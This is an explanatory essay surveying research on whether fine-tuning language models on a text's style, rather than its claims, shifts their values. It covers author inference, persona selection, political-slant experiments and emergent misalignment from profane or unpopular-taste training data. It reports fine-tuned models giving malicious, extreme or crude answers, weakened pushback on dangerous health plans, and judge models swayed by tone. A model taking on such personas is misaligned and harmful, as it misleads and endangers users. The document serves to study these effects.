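# Do language models absorb values from writing style rather than from stated claims?

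## How training text can convey values without stating them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, a skill it learns from an enormous body of writing. Along with grammar and facts, it learns judgments, such as which requests to refuse or what to recommend when honesty costs money. Some of these come from writing that argues openly for a view. Researchers also suspect that text containing no opinions can shift a model toward certain opinions if it reads like the work of people who hold them. If they are right, a developer who screens training data only for objectionable statements will miss some of the text that shapes the model's values.

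A value here means a consideration about what is good or right that shows in a model's answers and choices. The word implies nothing about whether the model has inner experience. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) use "belief" in the same functional way in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. By their definition, a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict its behaviour.

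### How a model learns from text

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next in the text gets a higher probability. Pretraining repeats this over a large share of the public internet and many books. The resulting base model will continue almost any document in almost any voice. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to produce the chatbot people know.

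Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Many experimenters save money by using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and train a small set of added numbers. An even cheaper method is to put examples in the prompt, which the model imitates for one conversation without any change to its weights. For example, a model may write like a pirate after reading three pirate letters in its prompt, but the letters won't affect later conversations. If a model fine-tuned on those letters still shows pirate-like tendencies in a new conversation about tax, the training has changed it.

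### Four things in a text that could carry a value

Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop which ladder to buy for cleaning gutters, and the shop writes back:

> An honest answer beats a quick sale. The cheap ladder will do you fine for gutters, so leave the big one on the rack. Mind how you go!

The opening sentence is a stated claim, meaning a fact or value judgement that the text asserts outright. Without it, the reply still shows the shop choosing to recommend the product that earns it less, and a reader could work out the shop's priorities from that alone.

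Text can also convey values through style, which is how it is written rather than what it asserts. Style includes word choice, tone, register, sentence form and format. Register is the variety of language suited to a setting, such as legal, casual or academic. The shop's register is casual. "The lower-priced ladder suffices for gutter work. We advise against the larger model" makes the same recommendation in a more formal style, and most readers will picture a different person behind it.

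Finally, the shop wrote "will do you fine" instead of "is plenty", and joined two clauses with "so" instead of separating them with a full stop. A reader can't learn anything from either choice. But over ten thousand replies, a computer can measure how often the shop makes such choices, and these statistical traces could carry information that nobody sees.

Style and values overlap. "Mind how you go" sets a tone and also shows some concern for the customer. Anyone trying to change a text's style without changing its values will keep running into phrases like this.

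### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

The argument that a next-word predictor ends up modelling writers goes back at least to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

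The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so no single set of beliefs predicts it well. Within an article, however, the propositions so far indicate which type of author is probably writing, and this narrows down what comes next. The network learned to infer the author type without any labels. A linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token recovered the type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

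Andreas's authors differ only in what they claim, so the experiment shows that guessing the author helps a model predict text, but not whether style is a good enough clue to the author. Style often seems to give current models at least part of what they need. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving a Claude model 125 words of an unpublished draft, from which it identified her. The model failed to identify a friend of hers who publishes little, but it named two other people from the friend's circle. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. This matters for values because a model that can tell what sort of person wrote something doesn't need to know who it was.

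In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 confidential peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, with no list of candidates and no web access. Its success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in its pretraining data.

A persona is the set of traits, values and manner that persist across what one speaker, real or simulated, says. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that a persona can stay the same when the register changes. Someone who writes formally at work and loosely to friends still has one set of values, so a model that has identified the writer predicts both kinds of text better.

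### Author inference and the persona selection model

Author inference is the hypothesis that a model treats training text as evidence about who would write it, and then behaves like that author. The identification results support the idea that models can infer the author from a text, but they provide little evidence about whether a model fine-tuned on that text then acts like its author. Most of the dispute is about this second question.

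*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the best-known account of how this happens. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the Assistant. In probabilistic terms, pretraining leaves the model with a range of weighted hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each later training example pairs an input with a response, raising the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the response and lowering the weight of the others. More than one hypothesis still has weight after training, so the prompt can shift the weights further. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains everything a model does, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the selected persona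 will be.

A small calculation shows why a faint cue could matter. Suppose 10% of authors are of type B, and a certain style is five times as likely to come from a type-B author as from anyone else. Before any text arrives, the odds on B are 1 to 9. Each text in that style multiplies the odds by five:

odds on B after n texts = (1/9) × 5ⁿ

| Texts in the style | Odds on B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
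| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | about 36% |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | about 74% |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | about 93% |

If type-B authors also tend to hold some unusual value, a reader who reasons this way will expect that value after three texts, even though none of them mentioned it. The calculation illustrates the idea but does not describe the training algorithm, which adjusts weights to reduce prediction error and does not compute such odds. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent evidence about one author, so three paraphrases of a single paragraph should count as closer to one text than to three.

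The arithmetic helps with an objection that a commenter raised under *The persona selection model* about emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow flawed examples such as insecure code. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers and hardly any from malicious ones, so the theory would have fitted equally well if the model had stayed well-behaved after such training. Marks replied that the training code looks egregious, with vulnerabilities that appear for no reason, and the commenter disagreed.

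Repeated evidence can outweigh a low base rate. If one programmer in a thousand is malicious and malicious programmers write this kind of code five times as often as the rest, one sample raises the probability of malice to half a percent, but five independent samples raise it to 76%. The increase depends on how much more often malicious programmers write such code. If careless programmers produce the same flaws just as often, no amount of code will change the odds. The commenter's wider complaint, that the theory's successes are mostly explanations after the fact, is fair.

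*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) describes a prediction that the theory did make in advance. If the Assistant's personas all come from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise text they wrote. Amram told a chatbot that it loved owls, or that it loved trains, and had it write plain sequences of numbers. A base model then scored each sequence twice, once under a header describing an owl-loving assistant and once under a header describing a train-loving one. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the evidence from one sequence, and adding these differences across sequences is equivalent to multiplying the odds above.

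A single sequence distinguished the two sources weakly, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Thirty sequences together scored 0.96. This is good evidence that traces of a persona build up across texts and that a base model can detect them. Amram's base model only scored the text, so the result doesn't show what training on it would do.

A model that has learned to represent an author well may still keep that author separate from the Assistant. Minder and colleagues put a well-behaved persona into the pretraining data of small models and found that the benefits shrank when the later dialogue training did not match that persona. So it probably matters whether an experimenter fine-tunes on plain documents or on answers in the Assistant's voice.

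### Rival explanations

A model could also come out of training with new values for reasons that have nothing to do with guessing an author.

Text that looks neutral may still make claims, or reflect a choice about what to mention and what to leave out. In that case, the model learned values from content that the experimenter missed, rather than from style.

**Training can shift a model along an internal direction that affects many behaviours.** A model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change in that list. If a shift that helps the model fit the training text is along a direction that also affects unrelated answers, those answers change too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calls this the accumulation account and contrasts it with an inference account, which is the same as author inference.

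In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a shared direction in the model Gemma-3-27B that tracks which of two tasks it will pick. Pushing along that direction shifted the choice from about 5% to about 95%, averaged across six personas. But a persona may itself be stored as a direction, so finding one does not refute author inference. Nadaf tried to separate persona from style inside a single 14-billion-parameter model. The model read identical answers under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and Nadaf recorded what changed internally. About 82% of the resulting persona pattern lay outside the pattern for style, though the overlap was still far above chance. In that model at least, persona and style are distinct but related.

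*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. The model's answers would then shift because it portrays all of its personas more crudely.

**Related models can pass on hidden traits.** Experimenters often have one model write the training text for another. In subliminal learning, this text passes on a trait even though it has no readable connection to that trait. *Training on non political but Trump style text* had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from an old essay on evolution in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. A commenter asked how anyone could distinguish the result from subliminal learning, since both models come from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini had labelled nearly all the rewritten passages politically neutral, but this is weak evidence against hidden traces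 because a model may not detect them when asked. In Amram's number experiment, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.68 when asked directly which source had written the same thirty sequences.

**Judge scores may reflect style rather than values.** Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. A model that has learned to be curt and boastful may get a worse ethics score even if its recommendations haven't changed. Judge scores are also coarse. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so the number of answers below a threshold mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score.

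### What a good test needs

To show that style changed a model's values, an experimenter has to vary the style of the training text while keeping its content fixed. The questions that measure values should be unrelated to the training text, because a model trained on a thousand brusque essays about evolution may have learned only to be brusque about evolution. It also helps if some of the questions have a fixed set of answers, so that the tone of an answer cannot affect its score.

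The experiment also needs a control dataset that differs from the main one only in the feature under test, because fine-tuning on almost any data changes a model's behavior. Nadaf measured how much training raised the probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. The increase was 128 units for a mixture of bad advice from four fields and 115 for a harmless mixture of the same size and spread. Without the harmless control, the 128-unit increase would have looked like a large effect of bad advice.

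Style and content are hard to separate in real text because people who write differently also choose different things to write about. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas, which include its claims, events and organisation, from the words that express them. When an AI had reworded a person's text, Fable 5.2 still recognised the ideas as human 99% of the time in their sample. They also found that rewriting by AI only partly hides an author's identity, since clues in the content survive. An experimenter who rewrites a politician's speeches in flat prose therefore still leaves clues to who the politician is.

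Adding a style to neutral content avoids that problem but creates another, because the rewriting model also leaves identifiable traces in the text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Researchers should therefore use the same model to rewrite a control dataset in another style, so that both datasets contain its traces. Using a rewriting model from a different family than the model being trained is another precaution, though an imperfect one, because in Amram's experiments one family's base model could still pick up part of the signal in another family's text.

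## Political views from a borrowed style and from slanted economics answers

In two experiments, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on text that most people would call harmless, and its political views shifted. Anders Woodruff changed the style of an essay on evolution and tried to keep its content the same. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) instead wrote economics answers in one dry academic tone and varied their political slant.

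Researchers already knew that training a model on politically slanted answers about one subject can change its answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race. Its answers about science then moved from −0.52 to +0.34, on a scale where −1 is left and 1 is right. A hundred such examples were enough to shift a model across topics. The training answers avoided overt political labels to look neutral, but they took sides on political questions, such as whether to build a border wall.

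### Evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

In Woodruff's experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini labeled most of the rewritten passages politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. Woodruff then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets: the Trump-style passages, an even mix of those passages and the originals, and apparently the originals alone.

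Each model took the political compass test ten times. The test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. The model trained on Trump-style text moved significantly towards the authoritarian end, and the model trained on the mixture moved less in the same direction. Woodruff's summary doesn't give the shift in points, which would help readers judge the result because small changes in the test's wording can move a model a long way.

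Woodruff concludes that the model generalised from purely stylistic features. There are several reasons to doubt the "purely".

The political labels ran from left to right, but the shift was on the other axis. A passage that mocks doubters and praises strength could be neutral between left and right and still express an attitude to authority. Trump's tweets are also full of value judgements in the form of boasts, insults and verdicts, and a model imitating them has probably added some to Wallace's text.

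GPT-4.1 was trained on a great deal of text about Trump's politics, so if it recognises his voice, it can adopt his views without relying on any general association between style and politics. One commenter compared the result to earlier experiments in which hints about a particular person made a model act like that person, and guessed that training on a dataset praising Gilbert Gottfried's films would make a model act like Gottfried. Recognising Trump and adopting his views would still be author inference, but an unusually easy case of it, so the result is weak evidence about styles that don't belong to anyone famous.

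The original essay is a useful control for subject matter and for fine-tuning itself, but it lacks both a loud style and any traces of GPT-4o-mini. A better control would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same 848 excerpts in the loud voice of another famous person with different politics. If both models became more authoritarian, the cause would probably be brashness or something else the two datasets share. If each moved towards the views of the person it imitated, author inference would look much more plausible. Woodruff describes no such control. The half-and-half mixture can't replace it, because mixing dilutes Trump's voice, any added judgements and any hidden traces together.

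Hidden traces from GPT-4o-mini are also possible, though researchers disagree about whether such traces pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights or even an architecture.

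### Problems with the political compass test

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers, none of them neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave it to ten models without requiring them to choose an answer. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. Most earlier studies had avoided this by ordering the model to pick an option, but Röttger and colleagues argue that a forced choice is weak evidence of what the model would tell a user.

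They also found that trivial rewording changed the scores. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its economic and social scores went from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions.

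Woodruff's ten repetitions measure the randomness in a model's answers but not this sensitivity to wording. If Woodruff asked all the models the same questions, wording alone can't explain the gap between them. But the gap might shrink or grow with different wording, so repeating the comparison with several wordings would help.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and collected 2,693 test results. The neutral datasets significantly changed the social score in three quarters of the tasks for one model and in every task for the other three. The political datasets did not change it more often. So a model's political compass score can change after training on text that has neither political content nor a striking style.

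This weakens Woodruff's result but does not refute it. Kamal and colleagues counted how often a shift was significant, which leaves open whether the neutral datasets all pushed the same way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training on sports loyalties changed a model's political answers, but not clearly towards either party. Woodruff, by contrast, found a shift in the direction one would expect from Trump, and a smaller shift from a smaller dose, a pattern that drift from fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce by chance.

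A model can score as authoritarian on the political compass by being strict and old-fashioned, without favoring censorship or rigged elections. As *testing the authoritarian bias of llms* points out, the test includes questions about free markets, sex outside marriage and the legitimacy of abstract art. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* proposes using the F-scale (a psychological questionnaire for authoritarian tendencies), the model's ratings of world leaders and its choice of role models. The F-scale would be a sensible addition here. The leader ratings would be less helpful, because a model that has adopted Trump's persona will have views on those leaders for reasons other than authoritarianism.

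### Economics answers that lean right or left

Graham and colleagues wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is that taxing consumption is better than taxing capital. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital gains and wealth, and the balanced answer covers the tradeoff between efficiency and fairness. All three use the same technical prose, and none contains a slur or a conspiracy theory.

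But the answers state claims, and anyone who follows tax policy can see which way they lean. The experiment therefore shows how far opinions about tax can spread, not that a model picks up values its training text never expresses. It also compares tones properly, because the researchers rewrote every answer in ChatGPT's friendly style while keeping its structure and content.

They tested the models with about 500 prompts on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits, and an LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change from the original GPT-4.1 over ten topics outside economics, including health, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Negative numbers are shifts to the right. The bottom row is for a smaller dataset of 62 practical questions on topics such as pricing and portfolio allocation.

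| Training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Economics, ChatGPT tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Business advice | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The model's answers shifted toward the slant on all ten topics. Its answers to questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

### The same slant in a different tone

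With an academic tone, the right-leaning and left-leaning models differ by about 0.4. Changing the tone while keeping the slant makes a difference of at most 0.08. So in this experiment, most of the effect came from the content of the answers.

Compared with the ChatGPT tone, academic prose pushed the right-leaning and balanced models slightly to the right and the left-leaning model slightly to the left. If academic prose itself conveyed a political leaning, it should have pushed all three models the same way. The tone seems mostly to have changed how strongly the models adopted the slant.

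Author inference could explain the results. The ChatGPT tone is GPT-4.1's own, so answers in that tone look like the usual Assistant giving an opinion about tax, whereas the academic answers look like someone else's. The results also fit another explanation, which is that text close to what a model would write anyway requires smaller changes to its weights, and smaller changes have smaller side effects.

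Even this modest effect of tone may come partly from the judge. Graham and colleagues also gave the models 159 questions with two options each, one coded left and one right, and scored only the letter chosen. After training on academic answers, the right-leaning model chose the left option 23% of the time and the left-leaning model 84%. With the ChatGPT tone, the figures were 27% and 83%.

A third measure used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to the Democrats by 0.047. Training on right-leaning economics answers reduced this to 0.008 in the academic tone and −0.002 in the ChatGPT tone, and training on left-leaning answers raised it to about 0.07 in both. The tone of the training text hardly seems to matter when the model can't write prose.

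If a slant survives a change of tone, it is in the content, which includes the choice of topics as well as the outright claims. An answer that discusses how taxes affect investment but never mentions inequality leans right even if each sentence is defensible, and the rewriting kept that choice of topics. So a developer who rewrites a contractor's answers in the company's house style shouldn't expect to remove the contractor's politics.

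Tone did affect how often the models expressed extreme views. The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", twenty times each, and had a judge mark the extreme answers. The model trained on right-leaning academic answers gave extreme ones 28% of the time, some of them about inherited differences between races. The rate was 2% with the ChatGPT tone and 8% with business advice. The original model and all the balanced models gave none, so neither academic prose nor a right-leaning slant produced many extreme answers without the other.

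The 28% is uncertain because it comes from only eight questions, and its 95% interval is 7% to 48%. Still, the combination makes sense if the model is imitating a particular kind of academic. Graham and colleagues observe that this model engages with race science when the question sounds scholarly but resists conspiracy theories.

The other test of extremity is harder to interpret. It uses 85 prompts that often push for hard-right views, for instance by presenting a bigoted claim as common ground. Extremity rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.28 after training on right-leaning economics answers, but it also rose to 0.28 after training on balanced ones. In a later run with more samples, the two did differ. Extremity was 0.14 in the original model, 0.29 after balanced training and 0.40 after right-leaning training. The increase after balanced training was still more than half as large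 as the increase after right-leaning training, so much of what this test measures may be a general loss of caution after fine-tuning.

The researchers repeated the work on Gemma-3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. The judge's scores shifted less, by −0.04 for right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 for left-leaning ones. Balanced answers shifted the score by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The two-option questions gave a more sensible order, with the right-leaning model well to the right of the balanced one. They are therefore better evidence of a rightward effect in Gemma than the judge's scores, which are poor evidence.

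### Workplace advice, music and wellness

Graham and colleagues also built datasets that a company might use. Fifty answers in the voice of a human resources consultant shifted GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15, about 90% of the effect of left-leaning economics answers. One answer advises against a full return to the office because it would hurt carers and disabled employees most. The value is visible in the text, but a manager reviewing the dataset would probably consider it good practice rather than politics.

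The music datasets contain fewer political claims. One consists of a hundred short answers from someone who prefers country to hip-hop and wants children to hear songs with clean lyrics. After training on these, GPT-4.1 gave extreme answers to 51% of the open questions about groups, and its answers to the Pew surveys were closer to Republicans' than to Democrats' by 0.058. Because musical taste is a clue to who a person is likely to be, this result is better evidence for author inference than any result from the economics answers.

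Another music dataset is written in the voice of a snobbish classical music enthusiast. The model trained on it moved right on personal relationships, by 0.19, and slightly left on the environment. A single internal switch between left and right wouldn't produce that split, but some professors might well hold both views.

However, the researchers also asked the models which way to turn at a fork or which side of a boat to choose. The model trained on right-leaning academic answers picked starboard over port 58% of the time, up from 47%, and models trained on left-leaning answers were more inclined to turn left. Conservatives have no particular preference for starboard, so this looks like an association between words, which would be expected if training had pushed the model along some internal direction for "right". *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization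 in Large Language Models* (2025) supports that possibility, since it identifies neurons that respond to political training whatever the topic. Graham and colleagues say in their conference slides that they don't know the mechanism yet, though they suspect personas.

Another dataset closely resembles Woodruff's design. The researchers wrote accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then rewrote the answers in the style of a polished wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and contamination. A judge rated a model trained on the rewritten answers as more credulous by about half the scale on both health and architecture. But the top of the scale represented wellness culture as well as credulity, so a model that had learned only the magazine's style would also score high.

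The test on dangerous beliefs is more informative. Users describe plans such as skipping chemotherapy, and the judge scores how firmly the model pushes back. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after training on the wellness answers, but it fell further, to 0.51, after training on right-leaning business advice, which has no wellness tone. The published samples also differ in content. The scientific answer explains growth rates and names *Listeria*, while the wellness answer describes the writer's kitchen habits. These results are therefore weak evidence that tone alone changed the model's judgement.

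When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of generic ones, the leftward shift halved and the rightward shift nearly disappeared.

### Five examples in the prompt

If GPT-4.1 infers from the text who is speaking, it shouldn't need 200 answers to do so. Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, putting five training examples in the unmodified model's prompt and telling it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

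On new economics questions, putting five right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model's answers by −0.21, close to the −0.26 shift from fine-tuning. On the ten other topics, the same examples shifted answers by only about −0.01 on average, compared with −0.21 for fine-tuning. Five left-leaning examples came much closer to the effect of fine-tuning, with a shift of +0.15 compared with +0.21. Few-shot prompting never reproduced the fine-tuned models' worst outputs.

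The model evidently detected the slant in both cases. One reading is that left-leaning examples match the character GPT-4.1 already plays, so it extends them readily, whereas it treats right-leaning examples as an instruction about economics and otherwise keeps its existing character. Fine-tuning would then change the character. This fits the persona selection model, but it also shows that recognising a text's author and adopting that author's values are separate steps.

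The researchers also prompted GPT-4.1 to be an economist who stresses market efficiency. Its tone changed a great deal, but outside economics it sounded like an academic economist without consistently expressing the views of a right-leaning one. So, at least when prompted, a model can adopt a style without adopting most of the values associated with it.

### Preferences of US and UK raters

In a small study, Stanford researchers looked for the same kind of transfer in a more ordinary setting. They used ratings that people in four countries had given to chatbot replies in neutral conversations. For each country, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on about 600 pairs of replies to favour the reply that the rater preferred. They then checked whether, for example, the model trained on British ratings answered international opinion surveys more like British people do.

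The models did not reliably match their own country's opinions better than other countries'. The US and UK models matched their own better by about 0.02, but the intervals included zero, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own slightly worse. The US and UK models differed slightly in style. The US model used more colons and the UK model more question marks, but only 3 of 22 measured features differed reliably. A classifier given all 22 features told the two models apart 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

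This result is very weak evidence. The training barely changed the models' style, so it could hardly show whether opinions change along with style. The model was tiny, and every version of it matched US and British opinion about equally well, which made any difference between the two hard to detect. The raters had only chosen between texts written by chatbots, so the training data reflected their preferences but contained none of their own writing.

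### Do chatbots lean left because of how they write?

Most chatbots give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found a libertarian-left lean across seven models and 14 languages, stronger in larger models and strongest in English. Woodruff suggests that the lean may arise partly because developers train chatbots to write in a style that the models associate with left-wing views.

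Woodruff refers readers to a comment by Sam Marks, who helped write the account of persona selection. Marks suggests that educated people on the internet tend to lean left, so a model trained to write like an educated person inherits their politics. Someone replied that other trained traits, such as harmlessness, probably go with left-leaning writing too. The essay *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* similarly argues that if a developer tells a model to care about "human flourishing", the model also learns that its character comes from the sort of circle where people use that phrase.

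A commenter on Woodruff's post objected that these traits don't imply progressive politics, and that someone eager to help, good at coding and direct would more likely avoid politics and consider whatever the user proposed. The commenter thinks companies produce the left-wing lean deliberately, by training models never to say anything too right-wing. Marks, by contrast, guesses that most political adjustments by developers push models away from the left, but stresses that this is only a guess. If Marks is right, models lean left despite developers' attempts to prevent it.

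The content of the training data is a simpler explanation, and Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) look for the source of the bias there in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues review are consistent with both explanations. In one, models took on the slant of their pretraining text. In another, models became more liberal after training on human feedback, which is also when a chatbot acquires its conversational style.

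*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment that nearly holds writing style constant. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, then had it debate users of different political orientations. The original model and the Wikipedia version more readily adopted the positions of left-wing users. The Grokipedia version favoured right-wing users, especially radical ones. Both sources are written as encyclopedias, so the reversal probably came from what the articles assert and whom they cite, though their styles don't match exactly.

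The balanced economics answers, which are educated prose with little slant, moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. This is a hint that such prose does not by itself make a model more left-wing. However, GPT-4.1 already wrote like an educated person, so it may have had nothing more to infer from the style.

It is also unclear how fixed the lean is. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in three countries and found that a model's stance shifts towards the user's when the question uses one side's terms or premises. A questionnaire therefore only measures how a model responds to that particular wording, and the model may express different political views to a user who writes differently.

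Style could well contribute to the political lean, but there is stronger evidence that content does. To test the effect of style directly, someone would have to train one copy of a base model on apolitical answers in a chatbot's style and another on the same answers in a plain style, then compare their political views.

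## Swearing, unpopular tastes and outdated bird names

Adding swear words to a text is one of the simplest ways to change its style without changing its facts. Swearing has no fixed politics, and models don't associate it with any single famous person. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes training the open model Llama-3.1-8B on encyclopedia-like answers rewritten in foul language.

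### Encyclopedia answers with swearing

The model first answered prompts made up of "tell me about" and a random Wikipedia title. An AI then rewrote each answer with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep it just as accurate and helpful. Some rewrites also insulted the reader, disparaged a culture or added speculation, so two models compared each rewrite with its original to filter these out. The researcher kept the roughly 2,000 rewrites that both models passed, read 30 of them and found them satisfactory.

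The researcher trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the sweary answers and another on the polite originals. Both copies then answered the open-ended questions used in most studies of emergent misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or what it would want if a user could grant it one wish.

An LLM judge scored the answers, and the researcher read the 75 it scored as most misaligned. Apparently 10 were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish but not malicious. The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. Since the researcher read only the worst-scored answers, these counts don't give a rate for the whole model.

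The malicious answers lacked the cartoonish villainy of answers from models trained on insecure code. When offered a wish, the model once produced a request for the FBI's complete file on the rock band The Doors. Another time, its answer told the user to track down a woman who had left it and described her in crude sexual terms. The judge gave both answers 0 out of 100. In answers about ruling the world, the model often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage. The researcher concluded that the model had come to answer like someone who swears a lot, and that its harmful answers were those of an unpleasant person rather than a villain.

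This is fairly good evidence that the model inferred an author from style. Encyclopedia articles don't discuss ex-girlfriends, and the filter was meant to remove insults to the reader, yet the trained model insulted a user who said they were bored. It showed attitudes that its training text didn't state but that people associate with a certain kind of heavy swearer.

A simpler explanation is that training may have taught the model only to swear, and the rest followed from the words already in the answer. A model generates each word based partly on what it has already written. After a swear word, the likeliest continuation is whatever tends to follow swear words on the internet, which is often nastier than encyclopedic writing.

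To test this, the researcher proposed giving the original model a sweary answer up to its first swear word and letting it finish. If the original model turns equally nasty, the training need not have changed anything except word choice. The researcher also observed that commercial models show misaligned behaviour when a prompt makes them swear, even without extra training, which fits this explanation. Multiple-choice questions would help too, because a model that answers with a single letter cannot swear first.

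### When the judge scores the tone

In a trial run, the judge model gave 10 out of 100 to an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault written for a bored user. The researcher then switched to a different judge model and told it to ignore tone and to accept swearing in a helpful answer. On the researcher's reading, about five in six of the 75 answers with the worst scores were still neither malicious nor selfish.

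To check the new judge, the researcher ran it on 500 of the original and rewritten encyclopedia answers. The bias was smaller but still there. It shrank most for answers that differed from polite ones only in their swear words, and less for generally gruff or sassy answers. An instruction to ignore tone probably works best when the judge can easily tell tone from content, which is harder with a gruff answer to a personal question.

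*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar bias in the judges of that time. GPT-4o-mini rewrote a model's answers in various ways, including one that made the tone obnoxious and sarcastic but kept the factual claims. The judges marked sarcasm down heavily but were fairly lenient about major factual errors.

The usual judging prompt can also count styles other than rudeness as misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a serious question about scuba diving in the voice of a short story. Carrying over the training style is a fault here, but a different one from harmful intent. Describing the training data to the judge and asking it to count only behaviour that goes beyond that style removes many such cases.

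*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that misalignment rates also depend on the choice of judge and the score thresholds, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. For example, if a small model answers that it is safe to poke a metal rod into one hole of a socket, the cause may be misalignment or a lack of knowledge about how sockets work.

Grading answers by hand avoids some of this. But the swearing reveals which model wrote an answer, so the grader's expectations may affect the result.

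### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started with three misaligned models, trained respectively on medical disinformation, lies and examples of cheating at tasks. When asked open questions about art, music and atmosphere, these models tended to prefer things that few people like. They were also much more willing than ordinary models to name a favourite. Woodruff then trained GPT-4.1 on these unpopular tastes alone to see whether it would become misaligned.

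In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names something unpopular. Woodruff chose some of these preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, using prompts that never mentioned harm. After training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 15.9% of the time on average.

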